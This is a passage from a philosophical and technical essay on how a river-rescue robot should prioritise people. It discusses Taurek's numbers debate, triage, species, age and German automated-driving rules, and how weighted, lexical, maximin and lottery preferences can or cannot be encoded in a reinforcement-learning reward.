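Chappell's paper also bears on the nearest-first behaviour. Suppose Carla is safe, Anna is four steps away and Ben is five. At a discount factor of 0.9, rescuing Anna is worth 0.656 and rescuing Ben 0.590, so a one-step difference determines who lives. Chappell discusses the intuition that a small bonus, such as a dollar bill, shouldn't settle a choice between two lives. A utilitarian can accommodate this intuition by treating the lives as only roughly equal in value, but he doesn't think a precise comparison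 is disrespectful, because a person can take both lives seriously and still let a slight advantage tip the decision. On his view, then, going to the nearer person doesn't disrespect the other.

To value people separately, an agent has to be able to pick them out. Chappell considers an agent that has never heard of a stranger named Harry. The agent can't have a desire about Harry in particular, so a general concern for unknown people has to stand in for one. A robot can value people separately without knowing their names. It can pick out the person at the post and the two at the log by where they are, as long as it can detect each of them and track them as they drift.

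### Do numbers decide?

John Taurek denied that a rescuer ought to save the larger group simply because it is larger. In the main example of *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977), a rescuer has a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each an even chance. He would do the same if the larger group were fifty people. He describes this as what he would do, and Doggett and Walden, both discussed below, doubt that he thought it obligatory.

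In his central argument, Taurek questions the claim that five deaths are a worse outcome than one by asking for whom it would be worse. Dying would be worse for each of the five, and for David, but none of the five would lose more than David would. Many people each having a minor headache doesn't add up to anyone having a migraine. If fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because five are worth more to him. But people's losses matter to him because of what they mean to the people who suffer them. In the river, Ben loses no more by drowning if Carla drowns too.

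Taurek also argues from what people may do for themselves and their friends. If David owned the drug, he would wrong nobody by taking it. If the owner were David's friend, he could give it to David. Yet friendship seems too weak to cancel a real duty to save five people. An army doctor whose duty is to treat five soldiers isn't excused from it because he likes somebody else better. Taurek concludes that, special obligations aside, there was never a duty to save the five.

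Parfit (1978) replies in *Innumerate Ethics* that these permissions are agent-relative. David may give priority to his own life because it is his, but it doesn't follow that a stranger may give it the same priority. This reply is especially strong when the rescuer is a robot. A delivery robot has no friends, and nobody thinks it may keep itself safe rather than save a swimmer's life. Even if the arguments from friendship and self-preservation hold for people, they don't show that the robot may leave Ben and Carla.

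Taurek's question about whom an outcome is worse for doesn't depend on who the rescuer is. Parfit answers it with the headaches. Fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one headache, and may be worse than a migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, there is still about as much suffering, although nobody feels all of it. People who add up suffering don't claim that somebody experiences the total. Parfit also denies that saving more people shows unequal concern. Each person counts for one, he writes, and "that is why more count for more". He sees some value in giving everyone a chance but thinks that saving the larger number outweighs it.

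A designer can accept this without adding up everything. Parfit allows for the view that we ought to prevent one person's much greater harm rather than any number of much smaller harms. A reward that subtracts a penalty for each step in the water can implement such a rule only if $K$ is large enough.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon wanted a reason to save the pair that doesn't depend on a sum. Suppose at first that only Anna and Ben are in the water, and the robot may save either. Then Carla joins Ben. If the robot still flips a coin, it chooses exactly as it would have without her. *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance* (Walden, 2014) quotes Kamm as saying that this seems to deny each person's equal significance. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) presents Scanlon's version, in which Ben's claim balances Anna's, and Carla's claim must at least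 be able to break the tie.

Doggett replies that Carla does make a difference even if the robot may go either way, because if it goes east, it has to take her out as well as Ben. He adds that if a fourth person, Dora, joined the pair, a robot that must save the larger group would have to go east with or without her, yet nobody concludes that this rule gives her no weight. One could answer that Dora would keep the larger group larger if Carla were missing. But Doggett says Carla could do something similar under the permissive rule, because if Ben were missing, her presence would still make it permissible to leave Anna. Insisting that Carla must make the difference between "may go east" and "must go east" assumes what Kamm and Scanlon set out to prove.

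Doggett shows, I think, only that the complaint on Carla's behalf is weaker than it looks.

 He gives no reason to prefer saving Anna, and he leaves Parfit's argument untouched.

Jens Timmermann proposed a compromise in *The individualist lottery* (2004). Each person gets one lot. The robot draws a lot, goes to the winner, and also saves anyone else it can there. Anna then has a one in three chance of being saved, while Ben and Carla each have a two in three chance, because a win for either brings the robot to both.

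These proposals differ only in the probability $p$ that the robot goes east. Anna survives with probability $1-p$, and Ben and Carla each survive with probability $p$. The expected number of survivors is $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Bradley attributes to Taurek the principle that everyone should get the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too, which here requires $p = 1-p$.

| Rule | Anna's chance | Ben's and Carla's chance | Expected survivors | What the robot must perceive |
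|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | That somebody is in each place |
| Individualist lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | How many people are in each place |
| Save the larger number | 0 | 1 | 2 | Which place has more people |

If Carla is hidden behind Ben and the robot misses her, a coin toss is unaffected. Under the lottery, Carla and Ben's chance of rescue falls from two thirds to one half. Under the rule that favours the larger number, the robot sees a tie.

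Scanlon objects to the lottery because comparing the two sides already takes everybody's claim into account. The fact that Carla is drowning is a reason to save her, and it is odd to treat it as a reason to give her a lottery ticket. Walden objects that the robot could just as well draw the name of the person it will abandon, in which case Anna would survive two times in three, and Ben and Carla only one time in three. He sees no way to choose between a lottery and its reverse except by counting the people on each side, which the individualist lottery was supposed to avoid. Timmermann's side could reply that the robot should draw the name of the person to save, because a person in danger has a claim to be rescued and nobody has a claim to be left.

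Hirose, in *The New Taurek Problem*, asks what these views imply when the rescuer can decide how people are grouped. A ship with a crew of six is sinking, and it has two lifeboats that hold up to five people each. A rescuer can reach only one lifeboat in time but can tell the crew by radio how to divide themselves. If the rescuer will flip a coin, every division gives each sailor an even chance and saves three people on average, but only an even split guarantees three survivors. Under the individualist lottery, an even split also saves three on average, while a split of one and five saves 4.33. Hirose argues that supporters of either method have to be indifferent between the divisions, because they care only that each person has the right chance or the right number of lots. He finds this implausible and recommends saving the larger number. *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*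 (Saunders, 2009) rejects earlier objections by Scanlon and Hirose and argues for weighted lotteries from fairness and Pareto-optimality, the condition that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

Walden's own argument suits a designer particularly well, because a designer chooses the rule before anybody falls in. He points out that chance determines who ends up in the larger group. A rescuer who knows only that three people are on one island and two on another has no reason to think that any particular person is on the smaller one. Given only that knowledge, going to the larger group gives everyone the same chance of rescue, as a lottery would. In the river, a person who is equally likely to end up in any of the three places has a $(1+p)/3$ chance of being saved. That is 1/2 with the coin toss, 5/9 with the individualist lottery and 2/3 if the robot always saves the larger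 number. All three people would do best to agree in advance that the robot should always save the larger number.

The argument is weaker when people do not have an equal chance of being in each position. If Anna always falls in alone at the same spot, like one of the people in Dargasz's bridge world, a rule that favours pairs will predictably work against her. Taurek makes a related point, which Parfit discusses, that if everyone has paid for a rescue service, it would be unfair to charge David a share and then leave him. Parfit answers that the five should pay David's share. A town could likewise pay Anna's share, or spend the money on a railing where she walks.

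Philosophers still disagree about whether to save the larger number. Spiegel (2025), in *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity*, concludes that a recent attempt to combine equal respect for individuals with counting lives doesn't explain how the separate values of people's lives become a value for the group. Even so, the case for saving the larger number seems strongest for a robot. It has no friends to favour, somebody must fix its rule in advance, and saving the larger number gives most people a better chance of rescue. If the groups are exactly equal in size, a coin toss doesn't reduce the number of people saved. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, would extend the coin toss to near-ties, such as a million people against a million and one. Whether a reward can express a lottery is a separate, technical problem.

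### Urgency and the chance of survival

So far, all three people could hold on equally long. If Ben and Carla can last 15 steps and Anna only eight, the robot may be able to save everyone by going to Anna first. Hardly anyone would object, because Ben and Carla would only have to wait longer in the cold water. Even Taurek has no reason to flip a coin when the robot can save everybody.

Emergency services use urgency in much the same way. START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a protocol for accidents with more casualties than responders can treat at once. The Newport Beach Fire Department and Hoag Hospital in California developed it in the 1980s. Responders first ask everyone who can walk to move aside, and these people wait longest. A patient who still doesn't breathe after a responder opens the airway counts as dead or beyond help. Patients who start breathing again, breathe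 more than 30 times a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or cannot follow a simple command need immediate treatment. The rest can wait for a while. The protocol is meant to direct responders' limited time to the patients they are most likely to save, ahead of both those who can wait and those whom treatment is unlikely to save.

A robot that ranks people only by urgency can lose lives it could have saved, because it may go first to someone it can no longer reach. But taking the chance of success into account can be unfair. Suppose a rescue would succeed with probability 0.9 for Anna, in the west, and 0.4 each for Ben and Carla, in the east. Going west saves 0.9 people on average and going east saves 0.8, so a robot that maximises expected survivors goes to Anna. If Ben's and Carla's chances are low because they are frail or disabled, the rule puts them last for a condition that already makes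 their lives harder.

One reply is to give everybody an equal chance of survival, but this can greatly reduce the expected number of survivors. Suppose Carla is safe, and a rescue would succeed with probability 0.9 for Anna and 0.45 for Ben. To give them equal chances, the robot has to go to Ben twice as often as to Anna. Each then survives with probability 0.3, and the expected number of survivors is 0.6. That number is 0.675 if the robot flips a fair coin, and 0.9 if it always goes to Anna. A more modest reply is to count only the chance of surviving the present danger, and ignore how long or how well the person may live afterwards. This still disadvantages frail people, but only where their frailty makes the rescue less likely to succeed.

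To apply such a rule, a robot would have to estimate how long each person can stay afloat, using their movement, the height of their head above the water, the temperature and the time since they fell in. Noise is a poor guide because drowning people often can't call out. START is no substitute, because responders apply it to patients they can touch, and it doesn't rank patients within a category. If Anna, Ben and Carla all need immediate help, START doesn't settle the question about numbers.

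### Species

Now suppose that Carla is a dog, so the robot can save either Anna alone or both Ben and the dog. The best argument for putting people first is probably that a person's death usually ends plans, relationships and responsibilities of a kind that a dog doesn't have. Peter Singer has long argued that species alone can't justify a difference in treatment and that similar interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. But he also thinks that killing a being that can see itself as having a future is usually worse than killing one that can't, so even he has grounds for saving most people before a dog.

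If priority depends on capacities, a newborn baby or someone with a severe cognitive disability may rank below other people, and perhaps no higher than some animals. A designer can answer that the robot should use species as a boundary so that nobody has to rank human beings by capacity. That is a reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't prove that every human life matters more than every animal's.

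The rule also needs a limited scope. "Human life before animals" does not settle the choice between Anna and Ben with the dog, because the robot can save one human life either way. The robot could choose Ben because it would also save the dog. A designer who finds this insulting to Anna can exclude animals from choices between people and have the robot flip a coin, but then the dog dies whenever Anna wins the flip.

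To follow either version, the robot has to tell people from animals when little more than a head is visible. The two mistakes it could make are not equally serious. It may save a dog and leave a person if it mistakes the dog for a child, and it will put a child after every adult in the river if it mistakes the child for a dog.

### Age and other personal features

People who defend counting lives usually add that other things must be equal. Taurek observes that this condition allows facts about the individuals to matter, such as that the one person is about to discover a wonder drug, or that the five are old and unloved. If the rescuer's task is to prevent the worse outcome, such facts seem relevant. A designer who wants the robot to count people without grading them therefore needs a separate reason to exclude these facts.

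Age is the feature with the best case, because an old person has already had many of the years that a child would lose. Parfit argues, in discussing pain, that the worst-off person is the one whose whole life would have gone worst, counting past suffering. If the same reasoning applies to death, the person who would die youngest has the strongest claim. This view also has public support. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that saving the young over the old was among the strongest preferences, along with saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

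One objection to putting the young first is that a person of 70 who drowns loses everything they still have, and may care about it just as much as a person of 20. Priority for the young also resembles forms of discrimination that almost everybody rejects. Defenders reply that age is unlike race or sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so the rule treats people alike over a whole life. This reply is weaker for people who are already old when a town introduces the rule, since they never benefited from it when they were young.

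A robot would have to estimate age from wet faces at a distance. If the rule ranked people by year of birth, small errors in those estimates would determine who lived. A rule that only distinguished children from adults would need less precision. Occupation, wealth and character are far worse criteria, because the robot can't see them and would need a database that ranks citizens for rescue.

### A prior assignment

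Suppose the robot is on duty as Anna's lifeguard. Taurek says that special obligations can come from contracts and promises, and that parents have them to their children and perhaps doctors to their regular patients. He distinguishes these obligations from liking somebody, which may explain a choice but doesn't make it a duty. An assignment can matter morally because the other person relies on it. Anna may have gone into the water only because somebody had promised to watch her. Assignments also prevent confusion among several rescuers, since without them two robots may both go to the nearest swimmer and leave another swimmer alone.

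The obvious objection is that Ben and Carla never agreed to come second. If Anna bought her assignment, the rule lets rich people buy priority in an emergency. A town can partly meet this objection by assigning a robot to every swimmer or by assigning robots according to risk. It would still have to decide whether an assignment only breaks ties or also justifies saving one person instead of two. Taurek mentions the idea that a contract with one person could override the reasons for saving five. For a public robot, using assignments only to break ties is easier to defend, because the town also has a duty to Ben and Carla.

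The robot must be able to recognise Anna, or at least a tag she wears, and it must store the assignment where a scene with other people in danger won't erase it. A designer can test whether an agent keeps its assignment in such a scene.

### Who caused the danger

The robot may also have knocked Anna into the river, while Ben and Carla fell in for other reasons. Many people believe that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save. If Anna drowns, the robot and the people who sent it out will have caused her death, but if Ben or Carla drowns, they will only have failed to prevent it. On this view, Anna has a claim against them that Ben and Carla do not have.

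One objection is that the push has already happened. The robot can now decide only whom to save, and Ben and Carla have as much to lose as Anna. If it saves her to keep a death off its operator's record, two people die for that reason. A defender can reply that Anna has a claim to be rescued first regardless of the operator's record, because the operator put her at risk to make a delivery and owes it to her to repair the harm. This seems a good reason to save her first when the robot must choose between her and one other person, but it is less convincing when two others would die.

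The people in the water may also have contributed to the danger. Ben may have jumped in for a bet, or pushed Anna. An agent with only a few seconds to act can't judge well who is at fault, and a reckless swimmer needs rescue as much as anyone else. These are reasons against putting Ben last, as some people would.

The current state of the river does not show who is responsible. Dargasz's robot sees only current positions, so it would need a memory of its collisions and a way to track the person it hit. Determining fault would require even more information, since a camera may show that Ben touched Anna without showing whether he pushed her or slipped.

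### What German rules permit

Germany has official guidance on a related problem, how an automated car should behave when it can't avoid an accident. An ethics commission appointed by the transport minister and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 rules in June 2017. The rules put human life above all other legally protected interests. Within the limits of technology, cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The rules strictly prohibit any distinction between people by personal features, such as age, sex, and physical or mental constitution.

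They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, but add that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission explains this apparent contradiction with an argument similar to Walden's, that such programming may be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be. The background is a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The commission acknowledged that its members had not settled every question about such dilemmas.

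The commission's rules are recommendations, but the German law on autonomous driving, which took effect on 28 July 2021, is binding. It added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one of several protected interests is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every possible path endangers human lives, the system may not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics. The statute doesn't repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims. Because the number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic, a designer might read the duty to reduce harm as permission to count them, but the wording doesn't settle this.

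Both texts are about whom a car may endanger, whereas the robot in the river is choosing whom to help. The ban on personal features carries over easily, because an old swimmer has as much reason as an old pedestrian to object to a choice based on age. The ban on offsetting carries over less well, because the 2006 reasoning concerns killing, and a robot that leaves Anna because it can't reach both places hasn't used her death to save the others.

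It applies more directly when the robot might push someone. The commission's rules also forbid those who create traffic risks to sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. The ranking that Dargasz's judge uses would let the robot knock Anna off the bridge to reach Ben in time. If the robot can come back for her, one could argue that it hasn't sacrificed her. If it can't, or if it misjudges how long she can stay afloat, a designer who followed the German rules would have to reverse the judge's ranking.

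## Putting priorities into the reward

Suppose the designer has decided who comes first, for example that Ben comes before Anna because the robot is on duty as his lifeguard, or that people come before animals. The per-person reward tracks each of them separately, so the designer must also specify how to combine the rewards. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be person $i$'s expected discounted return when the robot follows policy $\pi$. The designer can take a weighted sum of these values, rank them so that a lower-ranked value never outweighs a higher-ranked one, or have the robot maximize the lowest value.

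### Weights and distances

With a weighted sum, the robot maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,V_i(\pi)$$

Take the scene with Anna two steps west of the robot, Ben five steps east, nobody about to drown and a discount factor of 0.9. Let Anna's weight be 1 and Ben's $w$. Starting with Anna is worth $0.810 + 0.387w$ and starting with Ben $0.282 + 0.590w$, so the robot goes to Ben first only if his weight is above about 2.6. If Anna is one step away and Ben nine, the weight must exceed about 10.4. For a near person at $m$ steps and a far person at $n$ steps in the opposite direction, the far person's weight must exceed

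$$\gamma^{\,m-n}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{2n}}{1-\gamma^{2m}}$$

These figures, like the other river figures below, are calculations and not simulation results.

Giving Ben a fixed weight doesn't ensure that the robot always puts him first. With a weight of 3, it goes to Ben when Anna is two steps away and he is five, but to Anna when she is one step away and he is nine. A designer who tests only the first scene will wrongly think that Ben has priority. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't fix this, because the weight above which the robot chooses Ben then approaches the ratio of the distances, which is 2.5 in the first scene and 9 in the second.

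This may be acceptable. When Anna is one step away and Ben is nine, starting with Anna delays Ben by two steps, while starting with Ben delays Anna by 18. Many people who put Ben first would still pick Anna up first in that case. The thresholds are also much lower when the robot can save only one of them. Ben then needs a weight above 1.37 at two and five steps, and above 2.32 at one and nine, so a weight of 3 gives him priority in both scenes.

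High weights are more dangerous. Suppose Anna will drown at step 8 and Ben can hold on for 15 steps. If the robot starts with Anna, it can save both, reaching Ben at step 9. If it starts with Ben, it rescues him at step 5 and Anna drowns. The first plan is worth $0.810 + 0.387w$ and the second $0.590w$, where $w$ is Ben's weight, so with a weight above about 4 the robot lets Anna die to rescue Ben four steps sooner. Raising the weight to 11, to make the priority hold at one and nine steps, would therefore also produce this behaviour.

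A discounted reward mixes up whether Ben survives with how soon he gets out. The designer can separate the two by giving an undiscounted reward for each survivor and a small penalty for waiting. Ben survives under both plans, so the weight on his survival cancels out, however large it is, and the choice between them depends on whether Anna survives.

### A person and an animal

Under a strict order, no gain on a lower account makes up for any loss on a higher one. If account 1 ranks above account 2, the robot prefers policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ when

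$$V_1(\pi) > V_1(\pi') \quad\text{or}\quad V_1(\pi) = V_1(\pi') \text{ and } V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi')$$

If Ben's account is ranked first and the two swimmers are in opposite directions, the robot goes to Ben first, however far away each of them is. If the accounts are discounted, it will also let Anna drown to get Ben out one step sooner. A better strict order ranks Ben's chance of survival first, then Anna's, and then the waiting time. As long as Ben is certain to survive either way, the robot will save Anna.

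Few rescues are that certain. Suppose a dog is in the water instead of Anna, and the robot can reach only one of the two. It is sure to save the dog if it tries, but has only a probability $p$ of saving the person. With weights of 10 for the person and 1 for the dog, and no discounting, the robot leaves the dog only if $10p > 1$, or $p > 0.1$. Under a strict order, it leaves the dog for any chance of saving the person, even one in a million.

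Both results are hard to defend. With a weight of 10, the robot gives up a one-in-twenty chance of saving a person to save a dog, and eleven dogs would outweigh the certain rescue of a person. The strict order avoids both problems and fits the German commission's rule about animals, but it sacrifices the dog for even a tiny chance of saving a person. If every step in the water carries some risk, a robot under a strict order won't make even a one-step detour for a dog.

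A strict order is also hard to apply with a neural network, because its estimates for two plans almost never match exactly, so the robot would rarely consult the lower account. The designer could treat small differences as ties, but then two plans can each tie with a third without being equally good. If the tolerance is 0.05, a plan that saves the person with probability 0.90 ties with one at 0.94, which ties with one at 0.98, yet the first plan is clearly worse than the last.

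I think a very high weight on survival is the easiest choice to defend. With a weight of 1,000, the robot leaves the dog if saving it would lower the person's chance of survival by more than one in a thousand, and there will never be a thousand dogs in the river to outweigh the person. The designer can say exactly which risks the robot ignores, so other people can object. Here too the reward for survival must be undiscounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the person at step 5 instead of step 6 would add 59 points, while saving the dog would add at most 1.

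### The smallest weight that is high enough

Instead of guessing a high weight, a designer can calculate one. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, call their method ethical embedding. The agent has a reward $R_0$ for its own task, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking moral norms and a reward $R_E$ for praiseworthy actions. It trains on the single reward

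$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

The method searches for the smallest ethical weight $w_e$ at which every optimal policy is "ethical-optimal". An ethical-optimal policy breaks no norm, earns as much reward as possible for praiseworthy actions, and performs the agent's own task as well as these two conditions allow.

The calculation first finds the convex hull, which contains every policy that would be best under some positive weights. It then picks out the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical value. Finally, it finds the weight at which the most ethical policy overtakes the second.

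In the paper's example, an agent on its way to a destination finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, perhaps hitting another agent, or take the longer way past a bin. Three policies lie on the hull:

| Policy | Value for the agent's own task | Ethical value | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish anywhere | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
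| Carry the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The figure of 7 comes from solving $0.59 + 0.24w_e > 1.43 + 0.12w_e$. With a weight of 7.1, an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning learned to use the bin. A finite weight can replace a strict order here because a finite world has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the ethical gap between the best and the next best can't be arbitrarily small.

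Dargasz used the method to weight the moral part of her comparison agent's reward. She treated pushing as a norm violation and rescuing as praiseworthy. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the robot always began in the start state. Over all states, the method gave a weight of 3.56, because in one state the robot was about to deliver its package when it had to turn back for people in the water.

A simplified version shows why such a state requires a large ethical weight. Suppose the robot can deliver in one step, which ends the run, and somebody is in the water $k$ steps back the way it came. Delivering at once earns 0.9. Rescuing first earns $0.9^k w_e + 0.9^{2k+1}$. The robot turns back for a person five steps away if the weight is above about 1, but for a person 13 steps away the weight must be above about 3.3. The ethical weight therefore depends on distances, as Ben's weight does, and the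 calculation sets it for the worst case.

Dargasz then trained her agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below 3.56. By her own figures, the guarantee therefore doesn't cover every state, although the agent may still have behaved well in all of them. The guarantee also applies to optimal policies, and a neural network only approximates one. Her program collected states by random sampling, and a state it missed might need a higher weight. She considers the method unsuited to worlds in which an action can have several outcomes, although the rubbish example does contain one chance event. She used a weight of 2.39 for another of her worlds, so a designer who changes the map has to repeat the calculation.

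In the other world, the person in the water isn't at risk of drowning, and the robot can take either the shortest route to them or a slightly longer one on which it delivers the package first. The embedding makes it take the shortest route. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably be permissible, so she considers it open to debate whether moral duties should always take priority over the task.

The main limitation for choosing whom to rescue is that the ethical weight doesn't rank people. The method adds $R_N$ and $R_E$ with equal importance before it looks for $w_e$. If the robot must push Anna off the bridge to reach Ben in time, both the push and the rescue count toward the ethical reward, so the weight multiplies both. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every norm and leave genuine dilemmas aside. They follow Stuart Russell's argument that when every option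 has good arguments for it, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

A designer could use the same procedure to rank people, with Ben's account as the ethical reward and Anna's as the task. For a world made up of the two scenes above, it would return about 10.4. The agent would then act as it does under a strict order with discounted accounts, including leaving Anna to drown so that Ben gets out sooner.

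### A coefficient for each person

Other researchers set weights for individuals directly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, study an agent that learns to act in a place that others will use after it. When it finishes, in end state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1\,r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\,\bar V_i(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the acting agent's own reward for the last step, and $\bar V_i(s')$ is agent $i$'s expected return from then on. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_i$ sets how much agent $i$ counts.

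In one example, three agents want to reach an exit and lose 1 point per step. The second agent, a gardener, has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The learning agent gives itself and the third agent a coefficient of 1. If the gardener's coefficient is 0, the learning agent walks through the garden, and if it is 1, it goes around. If it is 10, the learning agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer way too. Raising one agent's coefficient can therefore harm another agent whose coefficient has not changed.

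In another experiment, two agents need the same key to make a box. The table shows what each agent earns when the learning agent's own coefficient is 1.

| Coefficient for the other agent | What the learning agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Goes first and returns the key | −25 | −33 |
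| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

Once the agent returns the key, whoever goes second loses eight points, so any coefficient above 1 puts the other first. In the river, Anna and Ben lose different amounts by waiting, so Ben needs a coefficient of 2.6 in one scene and 10.4 in another.

The values in the formula belong to the people affected, so they can reflect needs that the learning agent doesn't share. In the conference version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) describe a kitchen in which the next cook is allergic to peanuts. Their agent takes two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen. An agent that imagines itself as the next cook only cleans it, which leaves the allergic cook unable to work. A rescue robot could likewise use how well each person swims to estimate how that person would fare. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge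 that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes suitable coefficients hard to find.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the same difficulty for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. If the agent adds up the theories' values, a theory that uses smaller units, and so larger numbers, gets undue influence. They also point out that multi-objective methods can find the efficient trade-offs but don't determine which one to choose. One of their remedies is to divide each theory's values by their typical spread before applying a weight. If a designer did this with Anna's and Ben's accounts, multiplying all of Ben's rewards by ten would change nothing, and any priority for him would have to be set explicitly as a weight.

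Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over the states the agent meets, which preserves the difference between urgent and trivial choices. If the designer instead measured it separately in each scene, and the robot had only two plans, Anna's preference and Ben's would always have equal force. A weight just above 1 in Ben's favor would then send the robot to Ben even if Anna's life was at stake and Ben stood to gain only four steps.

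Normalising the accounts still leaves the weights to be chosen. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a one-minute delay to a medical delivery should carry a penalty of 10 points and not 50. They propose taking rewards from models that experts in a field already use. In one of their tests, a drone chooses a route for dropping aid over a disaster area divided into a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Its reward comes from published equations that use a square's area, population and economic output to predict deaths, people affected and financial damage. They report that rewards taken from models gave more consistent results than rewards they set by hand and tuned over five rounds.

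The models didn't remove the moral choice, though. Rigley and colleagues assume that the three predictions matter equally and multiply them, so doubling the financial damage raises the product as much as doubling the deaths. In the equations, higher economic output lowers the predicted deaths and raises the predicted damage. A designer of a river robot could use a medical model to estimate how long a person survives in cold water, but would still have to decide how many dogs are worth a person.

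### Concern for the worst-off

A designer may not want to favour anyone in particular, but only to make sure that nobody does terribly. The maximin rule chooses the policy with the best result for whoever does worst:

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i(\pi)$$

When Anna is two steps away and Ben is five, the lowest value is 0.387 if the robot starts with Anna and 0.282 if it starts with Ben, so it again goes to the nearest person first.

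Maximin gives the same values here as the state reward that the robot receives only if everyone is rescued. When outcomes are certain, the worst-off person is the one the robot reaches last, and the discounted reward for reaching that person equals the discounted state reward. A designer who replaces the state reward with maximin so that the robot will take individuals into account may therefore get the same behavior.

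In this scene, both rescues come sooner if the robot starts with Anna, so any rule that treats the accounts alike and ranks earlier rescues higher will keep that order.

Maximin does better than adding up the accounts when somebody may drown. If Ben has until step 8 and Anna until step 15, a robot that adds up the accounts lets Ben drown at a discount factor of 0.8. Under maximin, the robot goes to Ben first at any discount factor above zero, because a plan in which somebody dies scores 0. But like the all-or-nothing state reward, maximin gives the robot no reason to save Anna once Ben can no longer be saved.

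One repair is leximin, which compares the next-worst-off person whenever the worst-off are equal. With Ben dead in every plan, Anna's account decides. Another is to soften the rule by putting each account through a curve that flattens as the account grows, and then adding the results:

$$\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-kV_i(\pi)}\right)$$

An improvement then counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. The larger $k$ is, the closer the rule comes to maximin. In the scene where Ben may drown, suppose the discount factor is 0.8. If $k$ is 1, saving both scores 0.35 and saving only Anna scores 0.47, so the robot lets Ben drown. If $k$ is 10, saving both scores 1.46 and saving only Anna scores 1.00, so the robot saves both. It also still has a reason to save Anna after Ben has died. The designer has to choose $k$ as carefully as a weight.

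If accounts can be negative, a related function uses $\ln(x+1)$ for gains and $1 - e^{-x}$ for losses. A gain of 2 then counts for about 1.1, and a loss of 2 for about −6.4. Large gains still add something, but they rarely make up for a serious loss.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues illustrate how averages and worst cases differ with six agents who want to play with a doll. An agent that maximises the average return of those who come after it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximises the worst return, it leaves the doll where the most distant agent has the shortest walk. Their preprint also gives a version for named individuals, which replaces the sum in the reward with

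$$\min_i \alpha_i\,\bar V_i(s')$$

The effect of a coefficient depends on whether the accounts are positive or negative. In the river example they are positive, so giving Ben a coefficient of 3 makes him look better off, and the robot still goes to Anna. The designer would have to lower his coefficient, for example to 0.3, to send the robot to Ben first. If the accounts are penalties for waiting, a coefficient of 3 makes Ben's wait look worse and sends the robot to him. In most of the paper's examples agents lose points for every step, so a higher coefficient has the expected effect. But a designer who copied the formula into a reward for rescues would reverse the intended priority.

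### Why a reward can't prefer a coin toss

Suppose Anna is west of the robot and Ben is east, equally far away, and the robot can reach only one of them. A designer persuaded by the moral case for lotteries wants it to toss a coin. If it goes west with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$q\,R_{\text{west}} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{east}}$$

This is linear in $q$. If one side gives more reward, the robot does best by always going there. If both give the same reward, every value of $q$ is equally good, so the coin toss is no better than always going west.

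The same holds for longer courses of action. The value of a randomising policy in a state is an average of the values of its actions,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

so the robot never loses by replacing the random choice with the best action. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, whatever numbers the reward function contains. Weights don't change this, and neither does ethical embedding, since both end in a single reward that the robot maximises on average.

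The indifference matters in practice because a trained network's estimates of two equal values will differ slightly by accident, and the robot may then go west every time. If it does, and Anna usually falls in on the east side, the robot will usually fail to rescue her, even though nobody chose to give her lower priority.

Maximin can rank the coin toss highest if the designer applies it to people's chances of survival. Anna's chance is $q$ and Ben's is $1-q$. The smaller of the two is largest at $q = 1/2$, where it is 1/2, whereas always going west gives Ben a chance of 0. But if the designer scores each rescue by its worst-off person and then averages the scores, the result is 0 for every $q$, because either Anna or Ben always dies. *Be Considerate* uses this second method. Its worst-off formula scores the state in which the agent ends up, so the agent gets no credit for having tossed a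 coin to get there.

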